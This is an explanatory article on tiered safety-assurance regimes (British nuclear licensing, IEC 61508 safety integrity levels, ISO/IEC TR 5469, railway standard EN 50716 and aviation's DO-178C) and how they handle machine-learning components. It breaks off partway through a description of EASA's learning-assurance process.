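# Tiered assurance regimes for learning systems: mandatory and advisory requirements

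## What a tiered assurance regime specifies

In safety engineering, assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Industries that run dangerous equipment sort their systems into assurance tiers by the harm a failure could do. The tier determines which controls a developer needs, how much evidence must exist and how independent the reviewers must be of the people who built the system. Industrial control engineers use safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4, and aircraft engineers use design assurance levels, from E up to A. Nuclear regulators, medical device authorities and, more recently, lawmakers dealing with AI have their own versions.

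It helps to compare tiered assurance regimes on four points: what determines a system's tier, which requirements are mandatory, who produces and checks the evidence, and what happens after the system changes. The last point matters most for learning systems, because engineers developed most assurance methods for equipment that doesn't change once built.

### From hazard to tier

A tiered assurance regime starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong, work out how bad each result would be, and identify the functions that would prevent it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, sets out the steps in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft it opened for consultation in July.

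Analysts first name the function that a plant needs in a given fault. If a reactor loses its coolant flow, for example, that function is to stop the chain reaction. They categorise the function by the consequence of failing to deliver it and the likelihood that the plant will need it. Category A holds functions with a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B those that make a significant contribution, and Category C the rest. The analysts then classify the equipment. Equipment that forms a principal means of fulfilling a Category A function is Class 1. A back-up that contributes significantly to the same function is Class 2, as is the principal means of delivering a Category B function. Any other equipment that contributes to these functions is Class 3.

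Analysts should generally categorise a function before they consider any redundancy in the design. Otherwise a designer could fit two shutdown systems, argue that losing both is very unlikely, and use that argument to put each in a lower class, where there would be less evidence that it is reliable.

A Class 1 system should typically keep working after any single random failure, while systems in lower classes need not. Classes 1 and 2 should follow recognised nuclear, national or international codes, and Class 3 may follow an ordinary industrial code where no nuclear one exists. Systems in higher classes should be evaluated and tested in more depth. For software-based safety systems, the degree of independent assessment rises with the reliability the developer claims.

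Software engineering uses a more general form of the same structure. Standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2005) covers verification, which checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use. The standard defines four integrity levels, each with a minimum set of tasks. Higher levels also call for more intensity, meaning analysis across more normal and abnormal operating conditions, and more rigour, meaning more formal techniques and records.

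### Degrees of obligation

A tier is only as demanding as the rules attached to it, and those rules bind to very different degrees. From strongest to weakest:

1. **A law or licence condition.** The operator has to comply, and the regulator can stop the work. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces the 36 standard conditions of a British nuclear site licence. Under Condition 23 the licensee "shall" produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and under Condition 31 ONR can order a shutdown.
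2. **A "shall" in a technical standard.** This binds a developer who claims conformity, or whom a law or contract holds to the standard. IEEE calls the use of its standards "wholly voluntary", yet a developer who claims to meet standard 1012 at a given level has to carry out every minimum task for that level.
3. **An accepted means of compliance.** The regulator accepts a method as satisfying a binding rule without making it the only method. Britain's Approved Codes of Practice on health and safety work this way. An employer may depart from a code, but in a prosecution must then show that it met the law by some other route.
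4. **A recommendation to follow or justify.** The developer may leave out the control and must explain why in writing. ONR's draft treats tolerance of single failures like this: where it is not reasonably practicable, the safety case should justify its absence.
5. **A plain recommendation.** The developer may ignore it without explanation. The optional tasks listed in an annex to IEEE 1012 are of this kind.

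Laws, licence conditions and the "shall" clauses of a standard are mandatory requirements, meaning that nobody can gain approval or conformity by arguing for an alternative. Both kinds of recommendation are advisory requirements. The verb usually shows how binding a requirement is. In ONR's draft, eight fundamental principles use "must" because they closely reflect legislation and international obligations, and nearly everything after them uses "should".

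How strongly a rule binds is separate from how much it specifies. A prescriptive rule names the measure to take, while a goal-based rule names the outcome and leaves the method to the developer. British nuclear licences contain both kinds, with equal legal force. Condition 13 is prescriptive and requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people. Condition 23 is goal-based and requires an adequate safety case. An inspector can check the committee's size by counting its members, but deciding whether a safety case is adequate takes judgement, and the inspector needs some basis for that judgement.

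### How advice hardens: British nuclear licensing

Inspectors rely largely on ONR's own guidance. In *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR describes most licence conditions as non-prescriptive and goal-setting. It says it decides whether an operator has met the general legal duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable by looking to the law, Approved Codes of Practice, and guidance such as the safety assessment principles. Advisory guidance therefore helps determine whether an operator has met a mandatory requirement.

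The principles are formally advisory. ONR describes them as mostly guidance to inspectors, neither intended nor sufficient as design standards, and operators may take another approach if they can demonstrate equivalent safety. But operators have long had reason to treat them as more than advice. *The new safety assessment principles*, by the consultancy Risktec, reports that the inspectorate at the time stressed that an earlier edition had no legal status, but said it would use the text for all future assessments with immediate effect. Risktec concluded that licensees would be prudent to review themselves against it.

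As a result, according to the government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), operators and designers commonly mistake the principles for fixed requirements and follow them to the letter, because they believe this is the smoothest path to approval. They seldom push back, since they expect an extra control to cost less than an argument with the regulator. The standard also keeps rising, because the newest plant's design and safety case can become "good practice" for the next plant, with no clear link to any increase in risk.

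In one of Fingleton's cases, Hitachi GE submitted the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for assessment with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for that type. Some inspectors objected and cited a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, a plant of fundamentally different design, as good practice. One alternative discussed was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. The original design was eventually accepted, after significant extra time and cost. Contesting the guidance can also save time and money. The Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for proportionate earthquake controls on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

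The size of the effect is uncertain, because Fingleton had a brief to speed up nuclear construction and his review gives no references for its case studies. ONR's redrafting suggests that the effect is real. ONR's (2026) consultation document renames "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" and "Basic Safety Objectives" as "Regulatory Focus Levels", and states that these levels are not targets for operators. New names alone would probably change little while inspectors still judge adequacy by the same document. ONR also instructs inspectors not to seek further improvements once a plant meets a focus level, which may have more effect.

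Whether a requirement is advisory in practice depends on how difficult it is to depart from. The difficulty comes from who carries the burden of proof, how long the argument takes, and whether the person who wrote the advice also decides the outcome.

### Three kinds of independence

The people who check the evidence can be more or less independent of the people who built the system. A study from the National Academies Press describes independence as the reviewing team's freedom to operate without interference or restraint. IEEE 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence, each of which guards against a different failure.

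*Technical independence* means that the reviewers took no part in the development. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools. This prevents shared blind spots, in which a reviewer does not think to question an assumption they helped choose. NASA reports that even on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, with its best engineers involved, problems surfaced well into operations, and that new tools and perspectives keep revealing issues in such systems.

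*Managerial independence* means that an organisation outside the development and programme management is responsible for the review. The reviewers decide which parts to examine, how and when, and they report without needing the developer's permission. Without this independence, a project manager could steer them away from the weakest component or hold back an awkward finding until after launch.

*Financial independence* places control of the review budget outside the development organisation, so that the developer cannot cut funding for a review that is going badly. The pressure to cut peaks when review is most needed. According to the National Academies Press study, large late changes call for more independent checking, but tight deadlines and budgets push managers to reduce it.

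A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack the others. For example, an outside consultancy that the developer hires, pays and directs may be only technically independent. In *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, Malaysia's national digital department expects the reviewers whom government agencies hire to have all three kinds, and to be seen to have them. British nuclear safety committees have a weaker form of independence. The operator appoints the members, and only one of the seven has to be independent of its operations. ONR's oversight makes up for some of this. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can object to a member, and receives a full record within 14 days of each meeting. The operator can reject the committee's advice, but it must tell ONR beforehand and give its reasons.

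### The safety case

What the reviewers examine, in nuclear power and several other industries, is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. ONR describes it as a trail that runs from claims through arguments to evidence. A tiny invented case, for a driverless vehicle that clears debris from a disused nuclear building, might read:

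- Claim: In Hall 3, at up to 1 metre per second, the vehicle stops before it touches a person.
- Argument: Its camera model detects a standing person at 5 metres or more, and the brakes stop the vehicle within 1 metre of a detection.
- Evidence: Results on 40,000 test images from Hall 3, none of them from the training set, and 200 braking trials on the hall's floor.

Real cases arrange many such claims in a hierarchy, with the overall claims in a header document and the supporting material beneath. Even in this three-line example, a reviewer would notice that the claim covers any person but the argument covers only people who are standing. The argument doesn't cover a worker who kneels to pick up a tool.

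A checklist of required techniques might instead call for a code review, tests of every branch in the program and signed records of both. The developer could complete every item without considering the kneeling worker, because no item ties the techniques to the claim that matters. But auditors can apply checklists quickly and consistently, and a developer cannot use a persuasive argument to excuse a missing test. Arguments can persuade without being sound, which is the root of several objections to safety cases. Many regimes combine checklists with arguments. In its draft, ONR expects high-class equipment to follow established codes and the operator to justify why each code is applicable and sufficient.

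The case also sets limits on use. Condition 23 requires the operator to identify the conditions and limits that safety depends on and to stay within them. In the example, these are Hall 3 and a speed of 1 metre per second. They define the operating domain, which is the stated conditions for which the developer gathered evidence. Outside that domain, the 40,000 images provide very little evidence. The people who drive the vehicle need to know these limits, which is one reason why ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presses operators to treat the case as a working tool and not as paperwork for the regulator.

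### How a learned system can change

The evidence in a safety case describes one particular system. For a machine-learning model, that evidence may no longer be accurate if the model's parameters change, because these numbers, set during training, determine its behaviour.

The parameters of a *fixed model* do not change once it is in use, so the test results continue to describe the same model. The safety case can still go out of date when the surroundings change, such as when Hall 3 gets new lighting or workers wear a colour that was missing from the training images. Condition 15 of nuclear licences addresses this by requiring periodic reassessment of every safety case.

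A *release-updated model* is one that its developer retrains and replaces with successive fixed versions. Each release is a new model, so the 40,000-image result applies only to the old one. Existing rules can handle a new release as they handle a replacement pump. Under Condition 22, the operator classifies each modification by its safety significance and documents why it is safe, and ONR can require the operator to obtain its consent before moving from one stage of the work to the next. The tiers thus apply to changes as well as to systems. The main difficulty is that a developer may want to release versions faster than anyone can review them.

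A *system that learns in operation* changes its parameters during use, without separate approval of each resulting version, so there is no natural point at which to repeat the tests. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the regulator, says that such systems adapt more easily to new surroundings and can improve with operators' feedback. It also says that they are harder to assure, because their behaviour can drift until it becomes unsafe. Unless it states otherwise, the report assumes that systems are pre-trained. ONR's draft principles leave little room for learning in operation in safety systems, because they say it should be possible to alter a safety system's logic or data only through secured maintenance provisions under strict administrative control. A model that adjusts itself during operation bypasses that control.

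## Industrial and railway control: safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, factory machines and railways rely on automatic systems that step in when something goes wrong, for example by closing a valve or stopping a train. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for such systems when they are electronic or programmable, IEC 61508. It first appeared in 1998, with a second edition in 2010, and several industries have derived their own standards from it.

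The standard grew out of doubts about software. Plants used to wire their safety logic from relays, and when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers questioned whether they were suitable. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), lists the reasons: software was harder to inspect than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and it was so easy to modify that updates might introduce new faults. All three objections also apply to machine learning.

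### From an overpressured tank to a tier

Lundteigen works through the case of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once every 5 years if nothing intervened. The owner will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The safety measures therefore have to make the event rarer by a factor of

(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000.

Suppose a tank relies on a single automatic shutdown function, in which a sensor detects high pressure and a controller closes the inlet valve, and that this function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. SIL 1 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per demand, and each further level is ten times stricter. The shutdown function is therefore SIL 3, which covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

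The owner could instead add a different kind of safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve. If the relief valve fails at most once in 20 demands, the automatic function can be allowed to fail once in 100 demands, because 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. This is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level. The multiplication holds only if the two safeguards fail independently, and it leaves no margin for errors in the estimates. The extra safeguard also lowers the tier of the automatic function. ONR's draft principles discourage the equivalent reduction in nuclear plants.

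These bands apply to functions that a plant needs less than once a year. For functions it needs more often or continuously, the bands are based on the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 means between one failure in 10 million hours and one in 100 million hours. Many railway signalling functions are SIL 4, a level that some other industries exclude as unrealistic to build and operate.

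A target probability gives a programmer little guidance, and the calculation behind it leaves out some kinds of failure. The SIL therefore also determines how carefully a developer has to work. According to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry guide for assessors, if software performs functions at several SILs, the developer has to treat all of it as having the highest one, unless the design keeps the functions adequately independent. A neural network that uses the same parameters for a safety task and a convenience task probably wouldn't keep the two adequately independent.

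### What the technique tables require

Tables in IEC 61508 list development techniques and give each one a mark at each SIL. The first four rows below follow Lundteigen's versions of the hardware and software tables. The last row follows Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
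| Project management rules for development and testing | M | M | M | M |
| Small modules with well-defined interfaces | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods, such as logic diagrams | – | R | R | R |
| Systematic checking of error-prone parts of the programming language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

The marks mean:

- **M (mandatory):** the developer has to use the technique.
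- **HR (highly recommended):** a developer who leaves the technique out has to explain why.
- **R (recommended):** the developer may choose another technique with similar capabilities, without a justification.
- **– (no recommendation):** the standard is neutral.
- **NR (not recommended):** the standard advises strongly against the technique, and a developer who uses it should justify the choice.

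A developer must justify omitting an HR technique or using an NR one. *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a support page from the automation equipment maker Omron, adds that the justification belongs in the safety planning and that the assessor should agree to it.

Developers sometimes have to select at least one technique from a group even though none is marked more strongly than R. Semi-formal methods belong to one such group of six. The tables also call for more thorough use of the same technique at higher levels. For example, project management rules need only low effectiveness at SIL 1 and SIL 2, but medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. For software, the 61508 Association's guide accepts testing based on judgement at SIL 1 and SIL 2. It calls for objective acceptance criteria at SIL 3, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised,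 and the highest rigour available at SIL 4, which can mean formal proof.

Many engineers never weigh these marks themselves. Manufacturers find it too costly to justify their methods again for each delivery, so they write manuals of suitable methods and often have an outside assessor certify them. The manual for one ABB safety controller allows a text-based programming language up to SIL 3, but without loops. ABB's programming tool will not load a program that breaks some of the company's rules, so a choice that the standard left open to argument becomes a fixed limit.

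### Who assesses the work, and when

IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment, and the minimum independence of the assessor rises with the SIL:

| Tier | Usual minimum | Minimum for novel, complex or much-changed designs |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
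| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* explains that an in-house body can qualify as an independent organisation if it has its own management and resources. In IEEE 1012's terms, an independent person has roughly technical independence, and an independent organisation also has managerial independence. The three definitions do not specifically require anyone outside the developer to control the review budget.

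Factors that favour the right-hand column include little experience with similar designs, greater complexity and new technology. A safety function that used machine learning would usually involve at least one of these, so a developer at SIL 3 will probably need an independent organisation.

It is less clear how firm these minimums are. The 61508 Association's guide marks them HR and NR, and lets a developer adopt less independence with a written rationale. *Functional Safety Assessments*, from Yokogawa, another automation company, reproduces the 2010 edition's table with the labels "minimum required" and "insufficient", which leave less room for exceptions. The guide dates back to templates for the first edition, so Yokogawa's version is probably the better indication of the current rule.

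An assessment must take place before the hazards are present, for example before a tank holds anything dangerous. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, sets out five stages of assessment. Lundteigen describes the first two, during design, as optional but advisable, because design errors cost more to correct later. The third, just before start-up, is mandatory. So is the fourth, which recurs during operation, for example every five years. The fifth covers preparations for dismantling. For each assessment, one or two people prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and spot-check the main documents. They rely heavily on the developer's own records being complete.

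### Changes and proven-in-use evidence

Any change to the tank's controller starts with a recorded request. The developer analyses the impact of the change before making it, obtains approval, and then rechecks the changed module and every module it affects. Depending on the impact, the developer may also have to revalidate the whole system. Even a new pressure setting can require the owner to revisit the original hazard analysis.

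The 61508 Association's guide also requires the developer to specify the permitted range and authorised combinations of operational parameters that can change in use, and to protect them against unauthorised changes. An engineer can do this for a pressure threshold, but it would mean little for the parameters of a neural network, because nobody can say which combinations of many thousands of numbers are safe.

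Changes also affect what a developer can claim from experience. IEC 61508 allows a developer to reuse software that did not follow the standard's process if its record in service is good enough, which engineers call *proven in use*. The 61508 Association's guide lists the evidence:

- auditable records of how many copies are running, and a justified estimate of their total operating hours
- a fault database that allows for under-reporting, and shows that faults are becoming less frequent overall
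- a planned use similar to the one in which the software built up its record
- a comparison of the resulting failure probability with the target for the SIL, with a statement of confidence

For hardware, the certification company Exida suggests requiring 30 million operating hours across at least 10 different applications. Lundteigen calculates that 1,000 devices would need 3.4 years to accumulate that many, and warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the data. A developer who wants to pool data from several software versions needs a quantitative justification for treating them as one.

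This is a severe restriction for a release-updated model. If a developer retrains a model every three months and runs 1,000 copies, each version accumulates about 2.2 million hours, or 7% of Exida's figure, before the next one replaces it. Developers of conventional software can often show that an update changed only one module, but retraining may alter every parameter in the model, so pooling hours across versions seems hard to justify. The restriction is even more severe for a system that learns in operation, because its copies may soon differ from one another.

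The 61508 Association's guide describes a way around the problem for conventional software. A developer can take an old release with a good record as the baseline, assess the development process that led from it to the present version, and comply with IEC 61508 in full from then on. This works only if an assessor can follow what changed between the two versions.

### The entry on artificial intelligence

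The AI row in the software table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers less than is often assumed. It concerns only the use of AI to predict and correct faults in a system. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this at SIL 1 and marks it NR (not recommended) from SIL 2 upwards. Part 7 of the standard, an overview of techniques, is more favourable. Analog Devices quotes a passage from it that describes AI as able to support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels of a system.

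Many writers nevertheless treat the row as a ban. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition "does not permit the use of artificial intelligence". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites the same table and concludes that the standards disallow or strongly prohibit probabilistic behaviour and repeated learning. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) correctly gives the mark as "not recommended" but describes AI as "banned" at high integrity levels in nuclear and aviation software standards.

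This goes too far for IEC 61508, because a developer may use an NR technique if the justification is good enough. Lundteigen's own list of definitions allows for this. At SIL 1 the developer needs no justification, as *AI at work* (2021) points out. The row also covers only fault correction, so on a plain reading the NR mark does not apply to a model that recognises people near a machine.

In practice, though, the NR mark is close to a ban. The standard lists properties that AI may compromise, including correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. Lundteigen explains why these are hard to achieve with a trained model: its specification is implicit in the training data, and reviewers cannot check its code as they would a conventional program's. A developer who wanted a neural network to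 shut off the tank at SIL 3 would have to persuade an assessor, probably from an independent organisation, that these problems did not matter or that other measures compensated for them. AI outside the fault-correction row avoids the NR mark but faces the same difficulty in other rows, such as those that call for traceable requirements. The 2010 edition offers no accepted way to make such an argument, which is one reason why *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing the tables with assurance cases for these systems.

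### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI

The main attempt to fill this gap is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469. It classifies AI both by the type of technology and by how a system uses it.

Technology falls into three classes. Class I is AI that a developer can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear function with hand-chosen parameters. Class II cannot fully meet those standards, but extra methods can make up the shortfall. For Class III, nobody knows of adequate methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

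The usage level describes how closely the AI is connected to safety. The examples apply the levels to the tank.

| Level | Use of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model reads the sensors and closes the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model flags a sensor that may be faulty |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool writes the shutdown logic |
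| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A model controls the inflow, and so affects how often the tank needs a shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A model on an isolated computer forecasts energy use |

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an adoption of the identical text, sets out what follows from each combination of class and level. Existing standards are enough for Class I at any level, and for any class at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to work out for the application. Class III at those levels has no known solution. Learning during operation is possible only at level D, where it cannot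 affect safety. At all other levels, learning has to finish during development because, according to the report, a model that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

The line between Class II and Class III matters most because it determines whether a neural network can be used in a safety function at all. Where that line falls depends on whether someone can identify adequate methods for the case at hand, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. The report offers the whole scheme only as an example.

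One annex reviews the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row and finds that most techniques still apply to AI, though many apply only to the conventional code around the model. Coding standards, for instance, suit the software libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Tests can execute every branch of the code that describes a model and still cover very little of the range of inputs. The annex also suggests that developers define a model change protocol during safety planning, listing the events that would trigger a change and the actions to take. This protocol is close to a predetermined change plan, although no regulator approves it.

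In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) points out that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody has to follow it, but that courts and other organisations may still treat such documents as a guide to good professional practice, much as British nuclear operators treat ONR's principles. Ladkin also objects that TR 5469 describes AI as answering queries with predictions, whereas an adaptive controller issues commands and receives feedback from their effects. This objection has some merit, but, as he acknowledges, TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output.

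### The next editions

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with actual requirements, is due to follow TR 5469. In an October 2024 presentation, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) placed it midway between TR 5469 and a harmonised European standard, which manufacturers could use to show that they comply with EU law. ISA also called IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated". In July 2026, Lundteigen said that the work of turning TR 5469 into a formal standard was still in progress and that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was current.

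The AI row may change in the next edition. According to the annex to TR 5469, the IEC is reviewing it and the neighbouring row on dynamic reconfiguration (software that rearranges itself while running). For dynamic reconfiguration, the annex distinguishes a robot that adjusts its own parameters as it learns from regular updates made through a managed process. If the next edition keeps this distinction, it could treat models updated through managed releases more leniently than systems that learn in operation.

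### Railway software: EN 50716

Europe's 2023 railway software standard, EN 50716, has a row titled "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which is broader than the fault-correction row in IEC 61508. The standard makes no recommendation on AI at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, and is more restrictive at higher levels. The committee responsible for it has said that the lack of mature methods for verifying AI makes it hard to relax the provisions now.

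In April 2026 the committee circulated a draft amendment, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part. The draft adds guidance but no new technical requirements. Most usefully, it clarifies that the table containing the AI row applies to the architecture of software that runs in the railway system, and does not directly apply to support tools or the production of source code. The AI row therefore does not cover the use of a language model to draft code or test cases, though other rules for tools still apply. For tools whose underlying models keep changing, the draft advises developers to record the model versions and consider keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce a result years later.

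The draft also suggests that such a row does not amount to a ban. It explains that if machine learning performs a function with a SIL, developers would have to build the software for the model and its training algorithm to the standard's ordinary requirements, and add further measures for the training process and the trained result. There would be little reason to explain this if the standard ruled out machine learning altogether.

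But the draft does not supply the further measures. It lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

- making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the model has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks, and with models that have learned correlations without causes

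The deadline for comments from national committees was 26 June 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

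## Airborne software: objectives, independence and machine learning

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in December 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. DO-178C mostly specifies what developers have to demonstrate and lets them choose the techniques, whereas IEC 61508 specifies which techniques to use at each tier.

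### From failure severity to assurance level

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers rate the worst effect of each aircraft function stopping or going wrong. The rating determines the design assurance level (DAL):

| DAL | Severity | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on |
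| C | Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience to passengers |
| E | No safety effect | None |

Regulators expect catastrophic failures on a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and major ones less than once in 100,000. Such rates suit parts that wear out, but not programming errors, which are present from the start. The DAL, like a SIL, therefore determines how thoroughly a software developer has to look for errors.

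A second safeguard can lower the required level, much as the relief valve lowered the SIL of the tank's shutdown function. If two independently developed systems would both have to fail before a catastrophe, ARP4754A, the aviation standard for whole systems, allows the developer to build both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C.

The level also depends on the kind of aircraft. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could cause a loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure could call for level A.

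### Objectives instead of techniques

DO-178C sets the following numbers of objectives:

| DAL | Objectives | Number that need independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, so the main extra demand at level A is more independent checking. The largest drop in objectives is between levels C and D. At level D, the developer no longer has to verify the detailed design, the source code or how much of the code the tests exercised. The remaining objectives mostly require the developer to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, and to control versions and records.

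Many of the other objectives concern traceability. The developer breaks the system requirements into high-level software requirements, breaks those into low-level requirements, and writes code from the low-level ones. Every requirement should be traceable to the code that implements it. All code should also be traceable to a requirement, because code without one might do something nobody intended.

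For most DO-178C objectives that require independence, a tool or someone other than the author must check the work. For quality assurance, the reviewers must also have the authority to insist on corrections. All five objectives that require independence at level C, and both at level D, concern quality assurance. In IEEE 1012's terms, DO-178C calls for technical and some managerial independence, but not financial independence. A single company can provide all of this, whereas IEC 61508 calls for an independent organisation at SIL 4.

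The regulator provides an outside check by agreeing to the developer's plans at the start, and it can audit the records at several points before approval. In the United States, the FAA delegates much of this work to engineers employed by the manufacturer but acting on the agency's behalf.

### Structural coverage at each level

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. It is an example of a kind of evidence for which the requirements become stricter from level D to level A.

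Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that reduce lift after touchdown. In an invented example, they should deploy if the pilot has armed them and *either* the wheels are spinning *or* the landing gear is carrying weight. A programmer mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or", so the spoilers deploy only if all three conditions are true.

- **Level D** requires no structural coverage. The developer tests the program against its high-level requirements.
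- **Level C** requires statement coverage, so every statement has to run at least once. One test with all three conditions true deploys the spoilers and runs every statement. The program passes.
- **Level B** adds decision coverage, so every decision has to come out both true and false. A second test, with all three conditions false, leaves the spoilers stowed. The program passes again.
- **Level A** adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the faulty code, this takes one test with all three conditions true and three more with a different condition false in each. In one of these, the pilot has armed the spoilers and the gear is carrying weight, but the wheels are not spinning. The spoilers should deploy and don't, which reveals the error.

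For a decision with *n* conditions, MC/DC typically takes about *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is about 11 tests instead of 1,024. Someone independent must confirm the coverage at levels A and B, but not at level C.

Coverage measurement supplements testing against requirements. DO-178C expects developers to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Low coverage indicates that the tests missed something, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code with no purpose. A careful tester might have caught the spoiler error at any level.

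### Why an optional standard became the norm

The law requires aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but it does not require the maker to use DO-178C. The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115D accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, and an applicant may propose another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in AMC 20-115D. An applicant who uses DO-178C has to meet all the objectives for the software's level, or agree any exceptions with the regulator.

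In practice, nearly everyone chooses DO-178C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and the equipment supplier Collins Aerospace, calls it "the definitive means of compliance" for airborne software. A developer who prefers another method has to persuade the regulator on each project that the method is as good. Suppliers also sell the same equipment for many aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, and the two regulators find it easier to recognise each other's approvals if both rely on the same standard.

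DO-178C also gives developers a more definite target than ONR's principles give nuclear operators, because it sets a fixed list of objectives and developers can tell when they have met them all. Developers of neural networks lose this advantage because they cannot meet some of the objectives in any useful way.

### Which objectives fail for a neural network

Traceability is the first problem. In conventional software, an engineer can derive each low-level requirement from a higher one and explain the connection. According to the FAA, training breaks this link because the learned model replaces the low-level requirements. A network may have thousands of weights, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. The engineer can still trace the ordinary code that runs the network to the network's definition, but cannot trace that definition to the requirements above it.

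Structural coverage can still be measured, but it provides very little information. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. If a small network controlled the ground spoilers, its code would consist mostly of multiplications and additions in a fixed order, with few decisions that depend on the input. The test with all three conditions true, which failed to find the programmer's error, would exercise nearly all of that code.

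Failure analysis also becomes harder. Engineers normally list the ways a component could fail and work out the effect of each, but the FAA warns that some abnormal behaviour in a learned system may not be identifiable.

A developer can still meet the objectives for controlling versions of a network, auditing the development process and testing the finished program against high-level requirements. These make up most of the objectives at level D, so the difficulties are much greater from level C upwards.

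### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's response is *learning assurance*, planned work to show that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as required, generalises to new inputs and tolerates disturbances. It is meant to check the data and training as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for design and code.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the model, and the two together form a W. For a camera system that locates a runway, the process might go like this:

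1. **Set the requirements.** Engineers define the *machine learning constituent*, meaning the model and the data processing around it. They specify how accurate it should be and its operating domain, such as daylight approaches in clear weather.
2. **Manage the data.** They collect and label images, check that these are accurate and cover the whole domain, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
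3. **Train the model.** They record the data, settings and training runs behind each version.
4. **Verify the trained model.** They measure its performance on independent images, and test how it responds to noise and unusual conditions.
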